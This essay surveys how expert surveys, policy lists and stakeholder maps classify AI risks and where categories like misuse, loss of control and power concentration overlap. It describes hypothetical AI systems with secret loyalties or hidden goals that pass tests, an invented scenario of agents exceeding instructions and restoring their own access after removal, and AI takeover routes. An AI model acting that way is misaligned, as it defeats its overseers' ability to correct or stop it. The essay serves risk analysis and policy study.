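# How expert surveys and stakeholder maps sort threats from AI, and where the categories overlap

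## What an AI threat model is and how categories can overlap

Researchers, governments and AI companies have described many ways AI could do serious harm. Criminals might use an AI system to shut down a hospital's computers, or a government might use one to watch its citizens so closely that no opposition can form. Some researchers worry more about AI systems that pursue aims their operators never gave them and that nobody can switch off. To compare these dangers, people group them under labels such as "misuse" or "loss of control". They then ask experts which danger is most likely, or sort organisations by the danger each works on.

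A threat model is a detailed account of how AI could lead to a serious harm, including the actors, steps and outcome. A category is a label under which a survey, list or map groups several threat models. A stakeholder map is a table or chart that arranges people or organisations by their concerns, roles or influence.

Funders can use surveys and maps like these to direct money to dangers that specialists take seriously but few organisations work on. Research groups can set priorities on similar grounds, and campaigners can search a stakeholder map for possible allies. All of them rely on the labels. If a third of the people who work on AI-assisted coups appear on the map under "cybersecurity", a funder will think fewer people work on the problem than actually do.

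### From a threat model to a category

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a threat model as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. A well-explored example is power-seeking, in which highly capable AI systems acquire power and then use it to kill or disempower humanity. Bales compares the exercise with NASA's planning for a space mission, in which engineers look for failures that are plausible enough to be worth preventing, even if they are unlikely. A threat model can also depend on assumptions about the future. Bales assumes, for instance, that no single actor will dominate the world in the coming decades and that change will stay slow enough for people to follow, and then asks what could go wrong. Two threat models can therefore differ a good deal just because they assume different futures.

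Threat modelling in computer security begins with an attacker, and some of the AI literature uses the term the same way. For misuse, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) has the analyst describe possible attackers and their motives, then work out what an advanced AI system would let each of them do. A company framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) likewise defines threat modelling as identifying "how different threat actors could leverage frontier AI" to cause a catastrophe. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, objects that some dangers from AI have no clear attacker, and prefers the term "risk pathway modeling". The objection seems right. Companies may hand one decision after another to AI systems because their competitors are doing so, and Bales counts the loss of human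 control that might follow among the routes to catastrophe, even though it involves no attacker. A definition that required an attacker would exclude this danger before any survey began.

Under either name, the analyst writes down a chain of steps leading to harm. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), the chain starts from an aspect of the AI system, such as a capability or a body of knowledge, and runs through intermediate steps to real-world harm. In one such step, a laboratory synthesises a new DNA sequence from AI-generated specifications without a safety review. Chin's account of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons similarly runs from a model with the relevant skills, to the release of an agent, to mass injury and death.

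Grouping leaves out most of that chain, and no single way of grouping is correct. Bales points out that anyone could split the harm from disinformation by the day of the week it was spread. That would be silly, but only because the split is neither natural nor useful. The choice of grouping matters in a survey because a danger split into three entries has three chances to receive votes, while one included in a broader entry gets no votes of its own.

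Chin addresses this by describing each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anybody intends the harm, whether the AI system succeeds at something bad or fails at something good, whether humans or AI systems act, and whether the damage is direct or a knock-on effect. Chin classifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as intended, competent, human and direct. Describing risks this way can show that two of them match on most dimensions but differ on one or two, which a plain list of labels can't show. However, Chin chose the six risks from those the literature commonly discusses, so the analysis still starts from the familiar categories.

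### Five labels and the questions they answer

Five labels recur in discussions of AI risk. Each describes a different aspect of a threat model, although they look like categories of the same kind.

| Label | Question | Answer the label gives | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Who or what acts? | AI systems act against the intentions of those responsible for them, who cannot reliably correct or stop them | The means and the damage |
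| Misuse | Who acts, and by what means? | People deliberately use AI to do harm, mainly through cyberattacks and weapons | What society looks like afterwards |
| Power concentration | What state does society end up in? | AI has let a few people, firms or states gain power that others can no longer check | Whether anybody planned it |
| Democratic erosion | What suffers the harm? | Elections, rights, public debate or checks on government grow weaker | Who did it, and how |
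| Existential risk | How bad could it be? | Human extinction, or a comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects | Everything else |

Writers disagree about where most of these categories begin and end. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed existing definitions of loss of control and found too little agreement for policymakers to work with. It proposes three degrees. *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. *Strict* loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as with human extinction. The scale is useful, but because the strict degree is defined by its severity, every strict loss of control is also an existential catastrophe by definition.

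*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) broadens the term "loss of control". It divides control into four aspects, including setting goals and being able to sense, decide and intervene to reach them, and counts a failure in any of them as a partial loss of control. By this definition, an agency whose goals defeat one another has already lost some control, regardless of what its AI systems are doing.

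Cyberattacks and weapons form the core of misuse, but Bales also includes surveillance and disinformation, which a government might use to weaken democracy or entrench itself. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define the extreme case as one in which AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Bales also lists the concentration of wealth and power as a harm, but uses the term for a structural drift in which the gains from AI go to a few people and countries, and excludes deliberate misuse.

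Democratic erosion has the weakest case for being its own category. Stead and Hobbs mention "democratic backsliding" alongside coups as a way political power becomes concentrated. Bales treats damage to democracy as a result of disinformation, which could sway elections, deepen polarisation or lower trust in the democratic process. Both placements are reasonable, and someone mainly concerned about elections could fit under either heading.

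Words for severity need a stated threshold. Chin calls a risk catastrophic if it threatens widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic risks. Bales uses "catastrophe" only for existential catastrophe. If a pandemic killed ten million people and the world recovered, it would be a catastrophe in Chin's sense but not in Bales's.

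### Four kinds of overlap

Since the labels answer different questions, several can be true of the same event. They overlap in four ways:

- One category contains another: misuse contains AI-assisted cyberattacks, so a list with an entry for each counts the same attack twice.
- One threat causes another: AI-written disinformation sways an election, and misuse has produced democratic erosion.
- Two threats use the same means: a criminal gang could break into a power grid, and so could an AI system that has escaped its operators.
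- A severity level cuts across all mechanisms: an engineered pandemic, a takeover by AI systems and a permanent world dictatorship could each be existential, while milder versions would not be.

Overlap is easiest to fix when one category contains another, because whoever draws up the list can delete one or nest it under the other. It is harder to fix when one threat could cause another. Bales suggests that cyberattacks could spread the knowledge needed to build AI-developed weapons, and a respondent who believes this has to decide whether to report the cyberattacks or the weapons. Some threat models, such as the polycrisis, consist almost entirely of these causal links.

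When different threats use the same means, the overlap matters most to someone looking for allies. An engineer who secures the power grid protects it against both a criminal gang and an escaped AI system, so two organisations on opposite sides of a stakeholder map may want the same law. Categories also overlap when a list includes a severity level alongside mechanisms. Choosing between them makes little sense because a threat can have both, just as an illness can be both viral and fatal.

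### One scenario under five labels

In an invented case, a ruling party expects to lose a national election. Its staff use AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to break into the election authority's computers. The agents alter the vote count, and the party stays in power.

The story counts as misuse because people deliberately used AI for a cyberattack. It also counts as democratic erosion because the votes no longer decided who governs. Whether it counts as power concentration depends on whether the courts can still order a new election, which the story leaves out. If they can, others can check the party's power and the label fits badly, but it fits well if the party has already filled the courts with loyalists. Loss of control does not apply, because the agents did what the party wanted, and the label concerns the intentions of the people responsible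 for the systems, not those of the voters. One stolen election is also not an existential catastrophe by itself.

Now suppose the agents exceed their instructions. The party asked for changes in three districts, but the agents also spread into the tax office and the police network, and they restore their own access each time the party's technicians remove it. This adds loss of control, and misuse still applies because the party began the attack. If the agents had instead made changes in a fourth district and then stopped on command, they would have gone against their instructions but remained easy to correct. *The Loss of Control Playbook* could include that as a deviation, but a definition that also requires a failure to correct or stop the system would exclude it.

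If the party's rule instead becomes permanent, so that nobody can remove it, power concentration clearly applies. Whether existential risk also applies depends on how far the rule reaches. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and reserves the word "existential" for those that are both global and terminal. Under this scheme, the permanent enslavement of one people is terminal but local. The party, or a bloc of governments like it, would have to control the whole world before existential risk could apply, and even then the answer depends on whose definition one uses.

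### Whether permanent rule by a few counts as existential

The narrowest definition of existential catastrophe covers only extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) states it as "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". The definition includes "premature" because physics will end everything eventually, and it refers to "life" rather than "the human species" because replacement by a successor species with the same capacities need not be a loss. It excludes permanent rule by a few humans, however grim, which is one reason Greaves looks for a broader definition. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, notes the wider definition but still uses "existential risk" interchangeably with extinction risk.

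In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) test the definition of existential catastrophe as extinction on a scenario in which a totalitarian regime controls the earth for thousands of years, with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano kills everyone. Under that definition, the eruption is the catastrophe. They argue that most of the damage was done when the regime took control.

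Bostrom's definition places the catastrophe at that earlier date. It covers any risk whose adverse outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". One of Bostrom's cases is a world government formed by a small group who control the first superintelligence (an AI system far beyond human ability) and choose its goals. Whether this case fits the definition depends on what those people value. A Nazi-style empire that lasted only a decade would be horrible, but it falls outside the definition because humanity could recover.

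Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, also uses the idea of lost potential and names three ways to lose it: extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that it cannot escape. A glossary entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, describes how Ord further divides dystopias by how many of the actors living under them want them. Permanent rule by a few would usually count as an "enforced" dystopia, Ord's term for one that only some actors want. LessWrong's glossary entry *Existential risk* lists permanent global totalitarianism alongside extinction as an example.

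Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that the word "permanently" makes it unclear whether Bostrom's definition covers a regime that leaves a slight chance of escape. It seems wrong to leave the regime out, since people have the same reasons to avoid it, but odd to count it if humanity later gets free. They instead define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability.

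Suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth 0, and the chance of escape is 5%. The takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 5. If escape later becomes impossible, expected value falls from 5 to 0, which is a second existential catastrophe because it destroys all the remaining value. Under this definition, permanent rule by a few is an existential catastrophe if it destroys most of the value of the future, and so is rule that is only probably permanent.

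Greaves also considers a definition based on actual outcomes, under which an event is an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. A takeover that everyone believed permanent, but which collapsed after ten years, would then not have been an existential catastrophe, and the people living under it could not have known that. Even helping somebody across the road could count as one if it led, through a long chain of accidents, to a permanent dictatorship a century later.

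Under all the definitions that reach beyond extinction, whether a permanent regime is an existential catastrophe depends on how good life under it would be, as well as on its permanence. *Beyond Existential Risk (2026)*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, accepts that a global totalitarian regime from which the world never escapes is an existential catastrophe. It also argues that a permanent dictator's society could be anything from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wanted.

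The same essay describes a permanent loss that is too small to count as existential. In its example, a strong world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction this century, but it would also bring more authoritarian control and less diversity, which would permanently lower the value of the future by 5%. If an undisturbed future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. The 5% loss is not "drastic", but it outweighs the extinction risk, and a survey that asks only about existential risk would leave it out. Two respondents who agree on every fact about a coming dictatorship could also give opposite answers to such a survey, if one takes "existential" to mean extinction and the other takes it to mean lost potential.

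### How respondents may answer

The response format, meaning how respondents may answer, can hide or reveal an overlap. A respondent who has thought about the stolen election might believe that it would begin with misuse and harm democracy first, and her greatest fear might be rule that nobody can end.

- If she must choose one label, she will probably pick power concentration, and her other two concerns leave no trace.
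- If she may choose the top few, all three appear, but not how far apart they stand.
- If she divides 100 points, she can show their weights, though every point she gives to one label comes out of another.
- If she rates each item separately, she can score all three as grave, and her ratings need not add up to anything.
- If she writes freely, she can describe the whole chain from break-in to permanent rule.

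Asking respondents to choose one label treats the labels as exclusive categories, meaning that each case can count in only one of them. Asking them to divide points among the labels has a similar effect when the points stand for probabilities, because adding the stolen election's full probability to both misuse and power concentration would count it twice. Free-text answers avoid this problem at first, but it can return when researchers code the answers to tabulate them, assigning one or more category labels to each by stated rules. If the rules allow only one label per answer, the researcher makes the forced choice instead of the respondent.

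## Category lists written for policy and research

Researchers and governments usually write lists of AI risks for a particular purpose, such as briefing ministers or telling companies what to test, and that purpose explains a good deal about which risks get their own heading. Most lists have headings for loss of control and misuse, but many have none for power concentration or democratic erosion. Surveys and stakeholder maps that reuse these lists will also lack headings for those risks.

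### Two earlier lists

Writers have often divided AI risks into accidents and misuse, depending on whether anyone intended the harm. *Thinking about risks from AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added a third category, structure. Chin cites the paper on risks from feedback loops and cascading failures in complex systems. In Chin's example, a minor disruption to a highly optimised supply chain sets off failures that bring down the whole chain. This can happen without an attack, even when each part works as designed.

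*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) uses four headings: malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. These describe where a catastrophe starts but not what it damages. Under "AI race", for instance, competition might lead companies or governments to neglect safety. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) mentions two results that Hendrycks and colleagues feared: wars so automated that people cannot step in before an accident, and mass unemployment.

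Neither list has a heading for power concentration or democratic erosion. Both sort risks by cause, and a democracy could fail through malice, a race between rivals or a series of accidents.

### The International AI Safety Report

The closest thing to an official international list comes from Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report series grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on this edition. It has eight sections on risks, in three groups:

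- Malicious use covers AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks.
- Malfunctions cover reliability challenges and loss of control.
- Systemic risks cover labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy.

Bengio and colleagues group harms by whether somebody uses AI to cause them, the AI system fails or behaves unexpectedly, or they follow from widespread deployment. They say that the groups are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. For example, they place loss of control under malfunctions, but acknowledge that somebody might deliberately design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, which would also be misuse. Their section on loss of control is mainly about *active* loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight. They discuss *passive* loss of control, in which people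 come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their control weakens, partly under human autonomy, which is in a different group.

The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), used the same three groups but covered more risks. Its systemic risks included labour markets, market concentration and single points of failure, the environment, privacy and copyright. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to that edition, also lists a global divide in AI research and development among them. Of these six, only labour markets still has a section in the 2026 edition. Human autonomy is new, and "manipulation of public opinion" has been broadened to "influence and manipulation", which also covers harms such as psychological dependence on AI companions.

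Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the report to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, to complement other bodies' work on broader concerns. They list bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what they dropped. Market concentration is not among the examples, and the narrower focus doesn't explain its removal very well, because labour market effects also come from widespread deployment and stayed in the report. Uncertainty can't be the whole reason either, because the report kept loss of control, which some experts consider implausible.

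Market concentration was only a partial substitute for power concentration. A country whose hospitals all depend on one AI supplier has a single point of failure, whether or not the supplier can defy a court. Still, market concentration was the nearest heading, and nothing replaced it. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw includes "concentration of power" among the impacts it reviews, but no section covers that subject. This may be partly because the risks are sorted by how harm arises. A few people could gain unchecked power through a coup, which is malicious use, or because their companies come to do most of the economy's work, which is a systemic effect.

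Democratic erosion appears mainly under influence and manipulation. Bengio and colleagues mention that political actors might spread extremist views and that the public might lose trust in information. They found little systematic evidence, in work published before December 2025, that AI manipulation was widespread outside experiments. That evidence is useful for assessing persuasion, but a government could also weaken democracy without persuading anybody, for example by using AI to watch journalists.

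### One legal definition and two lists

The sources define "systemic" differently. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that result from widespread deployment, while the European Union's AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose AI models. A single cyberattack on a power grid could therefore be a systemic risk under the Act but malicious use under Bengio and colleagues' categories.

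The EU definition has led to two very different lists. One is in the code of practice for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. According to Chin, its third draft, from March 2025, lists four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The draft's considerations for selecting risks include whether a risk is specific to advanced capabilities, has a significant impact, moves fast, cascades, and is difficult or impossible to reverse.

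Uuk and colleagues started from the same definition and arrived at thirteen categories. They searched three academic databases and removed duplicates, which left 1,452 documents. Three reviewers independently screened these, and 86 went into the review. Uuk and colleagues read the 86 rapidly and drew up the categories, along with a separate list of 50 sources of risk, such as surveillance capabilities and winner-take-all dynamics. They set out to record what academics discuss, without judging how plausible it is.

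Their categories include separate entries for power, governance and information, which shorter lists tend to merge or omit. *Power* covers the concentration of military, economic or political power in the hands of those who possess or control AI. *Governance* covers the failure of regulation and oversight because AI is complex and changes quickly. *Information* covers large-scale influence on communication and on how people come to know things. There is also an entry for *democracy*, which covers the erosion of democratic processes and of public trust in institutions.

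The table compares the three current lists. "Absent" means a list has no category for the label, though it may still appear in the accompanying text.

| Label | Bengio and colleagues | EU code, third draft | Uuk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Own section, under malfunctions | Own category | Own category: control |
| Misuse | Own group: malicious use | Split, mainly between cyber offence and weapons | Split, mainly between security and warfare |
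| Power concentration | Absent | Absent | Own category: power |
| Democratic erosion | Part of influence and manipulation | Part of harmful manipulation, at most | Own category: democracy |
| Existential risk | Part of loss of control, as its worst outcome | Absent | Partly covered by irreversible change |

A longer list also has a drawback, because one event can fall under several categories. In the scheme of Uuk and colleagues, the hypothetical stolen election from the previous section would count under at least security and democracy, and also under power if nobody could remove the party afterwards. The scheme also blurs the line between risks and sources, since the difficulty of governing AI appears in the description of the governance risk, while "rapid development outpacing regulation" appears among the sources.

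The thirteen categories may be incomplete because the search paired terms for AI with phrases such as "catastrophic risk", "existential harm" and "societal impact". It could have missed a paper on AI-assisted coups that used none of those phrases. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed important terms.

### Why the code leaves out power and democracy

The code's four headings omit democracy, which is odd because the Act mentions it. A passage in the Act explaining what counts as a systemic risk, which Uuk and colleagues quote, includes negative effects on democratic processes and disinformation that threatens democratic values, but not concentrated power. Of the code's four risks, only harmful manipulation is closely related to democracy, and it describes a way of influencing people, regardless of the purpose.

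The most likely explanation is that the code addresses companies, which can test their models for some dangers much more easily than for others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recognises three areas of consensus for such work: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour. These closely match three of the code's four risks. A company can give its model a hacking problem and score the result. It can also measure how much a conversation with the model changes someone's opinion, which may be why the code includes manipulation. But no test of a model can show whether a country's courts will still be able to overrule its government after the government has used the model for five years, because that depends on who buys the system, what their rivals have, and which laws remain in force.

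This is an inference from what the four risks have in common. Chin's list of considerations does not include whether a company can test for a risk. An entrenched regime would rate highly on at least two of the considerations, impact and difficulty of reversal. It would rate lower on specificity to advanced capabilities, since rulers have entrenched themselves without AI.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute supports the inference with a broader argument, though it does not discuss the four risks. It argues that much AI risk management leaves the work to developers and deployers, who concentrate on technical components, especially models. Harm often comes from how those components interact with institutions and people. After Hurricane Katrina, a focus on the broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure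 had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. Similarly, someone who studies only a model could miss the weakness of the institutions around it.

The essay reports a reasonable reply from some scholars, who think that regulation has to rely on the companies because only they have the expertise and resources to find and reduce these risks. They may be right about who should run the tests, but the dangers a company can test for may not be the only ones. If a survey took its answer options from the code, people worried about a coup would have no suitable option to choose.

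### Describing a risk along several dimensions

An analyst can use Chin's seven dimensions to rate a threat without assigning it to a single category, and can answer "variable" where no single rating fits. Gradual loss of control, in which AI displaces people from their jobs until many cannot afford basic needs and humans lose their autonomy, is harder to rate than weapons.

| Dimension | What the analyst decides | Gradual loss of control |
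|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anybody intend the harm? | Unintentional |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something unwanted, or fail at something wanted? | Competent in the summary, variable in the main text |
| Entity | Do humans, AI systems or both cause it? | Variable |
| Polarity | Does it come from one agent or from several interacting? | Multi-agent |
| Linearity | Does it follow a direct path, or involve feedback and cascades? | Non-linear |
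| Reach | Does the harm stay mostly with those involved, or spill over to others? | Internalised |
| Order | Is it a direct effect or a knock-on effect? | First-order in the summary, variable in the main text |

The ratings can separate risks that share a name. In Chin's summary, sudden loss of control, in which a single highly capable AI system takes over, matches gradual loss of control on only three of the seven dimensions but matches cyber offence on five. A survey with one entry for "loss of control" would therefore combine two different risks, and a respondent who feared one might think the other far-fetched.

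The ratings also help identify remedies. For intentional harms, Chin suggests checking customers' identities and disrupting malicious use. Such checks would do little against gradual loss of control, which nobody intends. That threat is rated non-linear, which points to safety engineering methods that examine a whole system, and multi-agent, which points to mapping how AI agents interact.

The method still depends on judgement, as Chin acknowledges. The two disagreements in the table come from one paper by one author, and several people rating the same risk would probably disagree more. Some ratings are also hard to accept. Chin rates chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as internalised, meaning the harm stays mostly with those directly involved, but a released pathogen could kill people who were not involved at all.

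A more serious limitation for anyone studying power or democracy is that none of the seven dimensions records what suffers the harm, or how badly. Chin says that AI-enabled surveillance in support of an authoritarian regime has similar dimensions to a weapons attack. Both involve people deliberately using a capable system, but the attack kills people while the surveillance takes away their freedom. Adding dimensions for the type and severity of harm would separate them, but also create more work. Rating the thirteen categories of Uuk and colleagues on the existing seven dimensions would already take 91 judgements, which is a lot to ask of a survey respondent.

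Rating risks is even harder when several of them form one chain of events. Chin gives the example of an AI race that results in an authoritarian regime launching an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. The regime intended the attack, but the countries in the race may not have intended it, so the scenario has no single rating for intent.

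## Threat models that combine several others

Some threat models don't fit into one category because the danger comes from several threats acting together. AI-written disinformation might do limited damage by itself, and so might mass unemployment, but together they could leave a country unable to deal with either. A survey that lists the two separately gives respondents nowhere to record their combined danger.

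### The polycrisis model

Bales sets out the idea most explicitly, as a "polycrisis" of interacting harms from AI. The argument has three steps:

1. AI causes several separate kinds of harm.
2. The harms interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The total damage causes an existential catastrophe, or is one.

Bales lists seven kinds of harm: four forms of misuse (cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and weapons), accidents such as a faulty AI system shutting down a hospital, lower wages or higher unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. The argument requires enough of these harms to happen, but not all seven.

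Some invented numbers illustrate the second step. If disinformation alone would do 10 units of harm and unemployment alone would do 20, then for that step to hold, the two together must do much more than 30, say 60. A list that counts only what each does alone would miss the extra 30 units, which are half the damage.

Bales's main explanation for the extra damage is that some harms weaken a society's capacity to respond to others. This could happen in four ways:

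- Rising inequality pushes people to seek a place in the elite. Those who fail may try to overthrow it with support from people who have become poorer, and the unrest weakens the state.
- Dealing with repeated attacks and accidents uses up money, staff and attention. Bales compares this with the Covid pandemic, which at its peaks left British health services with little spare capacity.
- Wealth protects elites from many of the harms, so the people with the most power to act have less reason to do so. An accident that closes a public hospital matters less to someone who can pay for a private one.
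- Disinformation leaves people with false beliefs and less trust in good sources, which makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

All four are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from crises that AI didn't cause. The pandemic shows that one emergency can exhaust a health service, but it doesn't show that several AI harms would arrive close enough together to exhaust a whole society.

Harms can also reinforce each other in a loop. Disinformation could make a society work less well, which could raise unemployment, and the resulting alienation could make people more open to disinformation. How much harm the loop adds depends on how quickly the effect fades. If the first round does 10 units of harm and each later round does half as much as the one before, the total approaches 20 units, but it approaches 100 if each round does nine-tenths as much.

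For the third step, Bales describes three routes to existential catastrophe. In *extreme power concentration*, the people with the best access to AI gain power, keep it with surveillance and automated armies, and face institutions too weak to stop them. In *systemic control loss*, rival groups have handed most decisions to AI systems, which compete for narrow interests or pursue easily measured targets, such as economic output, at the expense of wellbeing. In the last route, power-seeking AI systems take over, which is easier if they already hold a lot of power and society struggles to recognise the danger or agree on a response.

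The polycrisis therefore combines misuse, democratic erosion, power concentration and loss of control, all linked by damage to society's capacity to respond. A survey respondent who believes in it could choose any of these labels, but each would describe only part of the belief.

Bales claims only that the model is plausible enough to deserve further exploration, not that a polycrisis is more likely than not. The paper also deliberately leaves out good outcomes. For instance, AI might help defenders against cyberattacks more than it helps attackers, and a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. Leaving these out makes sense in a search for what could go badly wrong, but readers can't judge from the paper how likely the catastrophe is.

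### Gradual collapse and gradual disempowerment

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive risk involves an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources to pursue its own goal, that causes extinction or irreversible decline. An accumulative risk involves smaller disruptions that build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

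Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, surveillance has spread through democracies, and fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Unstable financial markets collapse, riots break out, and distrust hampers efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

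The cyberattack is misuse, but a healthier society might have repaired its power grids and recovered. It becomes an existential catastrophe because of the years of damage that came before it. Kasirzadeh's model connects misuse and democratic erosion to existential risk through this loss of resilience. She uses it to argue against treating "social" and "existential" risks from AI as separate subjects.

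One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without human extinction or permanent ruin. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of Covid and its economic effects showed. This explains why a collapse could become global, but not why people could never rebuild.

In *gradual disempowerment*, people lose influence over economies, states and cultures without the need for a collapse or a triggering event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that these systems serve people partly because they depend on people. Voters and consumers exert some control deliberately, but people also have influence because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, both kinds of influence weaken.

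Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits with states that live on oil revenue. Oil states depend less on taxing their citizens, so they can more easily ignore them. A government funded by AI profits could do the same, and with automated police and soldiers, it would also have less reason to fear that its forces might refuse orders.

People might not notice this at first, because they could grow richer while losing their say over what the economy produces and what the state does. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. They distinguish it from *absolute* disempowerment, in which people would struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems had outcompeted them for land and energy.

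Sensible efforts to fix one part of the problem can make another part worse. If people become unemployed, the state could pay them an income from taxes on AI profits. They would then depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes, which can lead to democratic erosion.

This threat model combines loss of control with democratic erosion, and its worst outcome is existential. But it fits a strict definition of loss of control poorly, because every AI system could do what its operator asked while humanity as a whole lost influence. It also fits power concentration poorly if no small group ends up in charge. A survey respondent limited to one label would have to apply it loosely.

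Chin puts both gradual models under the heading "gradual loss of control". Chin's definition requires a critical event that triggers a catastrophe, as in Kasirzadeh's model, but the example comes from a scenario of gradual disempowerment. The difference between the two models matters for prevention, because backup power stations could stop a cyberattack from causing a collapse but would not help people whose work is no longer needed.

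### AI-enabled coups

Seizing a country normally takes the help of many people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, and that AI could remove this check on their power. They focus on future systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. The people most likely to attempt a coup would be heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects.

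Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors:

- Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
- A few people could gain exclusive access to AI capabilities that would help them stage a coup.

Each factor connects misuse to power concentration, since people would deliberately use AI to take power. Secret loyalties also bring in loss of control.

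Suppose the head of an AI company secretly trains a military system to obey him, then sells it to the government. When he gives a signal, the system's drones surround the parliament and ignore the generals' orders to withdraw. The generals and ministers responsible for the system have lost control of it, because it is acting against their intentions and they can't correct it. The company head has full control of it, and if he stays in power, the result is power concentration. Both "loss of control" and "power concentration" are correct labels, and which one people use depends on whose intentions they have in mind.

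The two dangers would also be hard to tell apart before the coup. A system secretly loyal to one man and a system with hidden goals of its own could both behave perfectly in tests. Even during the coup, nobody could be sure which kind of system it was until it either handed over power or kept it.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup would make an AI takeover much easier. The plotters would have to trust AI systems to help them seize power, and they couldn't easily use people to keep those systems in check at the same time. If the systems' goals differed from the plotters' goals, they could seize power for themselves. The argument seems right about the opportunity, but the systems would also need a reason to seize power. A survey that asks for the probabilities of human coups and AI takeovers as exclusive categories needs a rule for classifying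 a human coup that turns into an AI takeover.

### The borders of extreme power concentration

Stead and Hobbs acknowledge that repressive governments and severe inequality already disempower many people and cause suffering and death. Their extreme case differs because it affects a majority of people and is entrenched.

The AI hardware market is heavily concentrated, but market share alone doesn't meet Stead and Hobbs's definition. They report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power.

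They also describe how power could become entrenched. A ruler with loyal AI systems wouldn't need the generals and officials who might otherwise remove him. Citizens would lose leverage if the state and the economy no longer needed their work. A growing lead in AI could put a country or company beyond the reach of its rivals. The death of a leader has often brought political change, but AI systems could preserve a dead leader's values.

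Entrenchment is a sensible way to distinguish this threat from ordinary inequality, but it is hard to recognise early, because a regime that will last five years may look much like one that will last five hundred during its first year.

The border with AI takeover depends on who holds the power. Stead and Hobbs's examples are countries, companies and human leaders. Bales separates power held by human elites from power held by AI systems, and Kulveit and colleagues likewise distinguish power concentrated in a few people from power handed over to AI. Their distinctions give four cases:

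| Outcome | Who holds the power? | How did they get it? | Can others take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inequality | Some people, firms or states | In many ways, with or without AI | Yes, though it may be difficult |
| Extreme power concentration | One person or a small group | By using AI | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | Mostly AI systems | People and institutions handed it to them | Not once it is complete |
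| AI takeover | AI systems | They seized it | No |

A regime could still move from one row to another. A dictator who took power with AI might leave more and more decisions to AI advisers, until the dictator's approval became a formality. A survey question would need to specify whether it covers the takeover or the later period when AI advisers effectively make the decisions.

### Whether combined models are too loose to use

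Kasirzadeh considers the objection that these models have too many interacting parts for anyone to estimate the danger or know what to do about it, and replies that the complexity is an advantage because it reflects how the world works. A realistic model can show which effects to monitor and which early warnings to look for.

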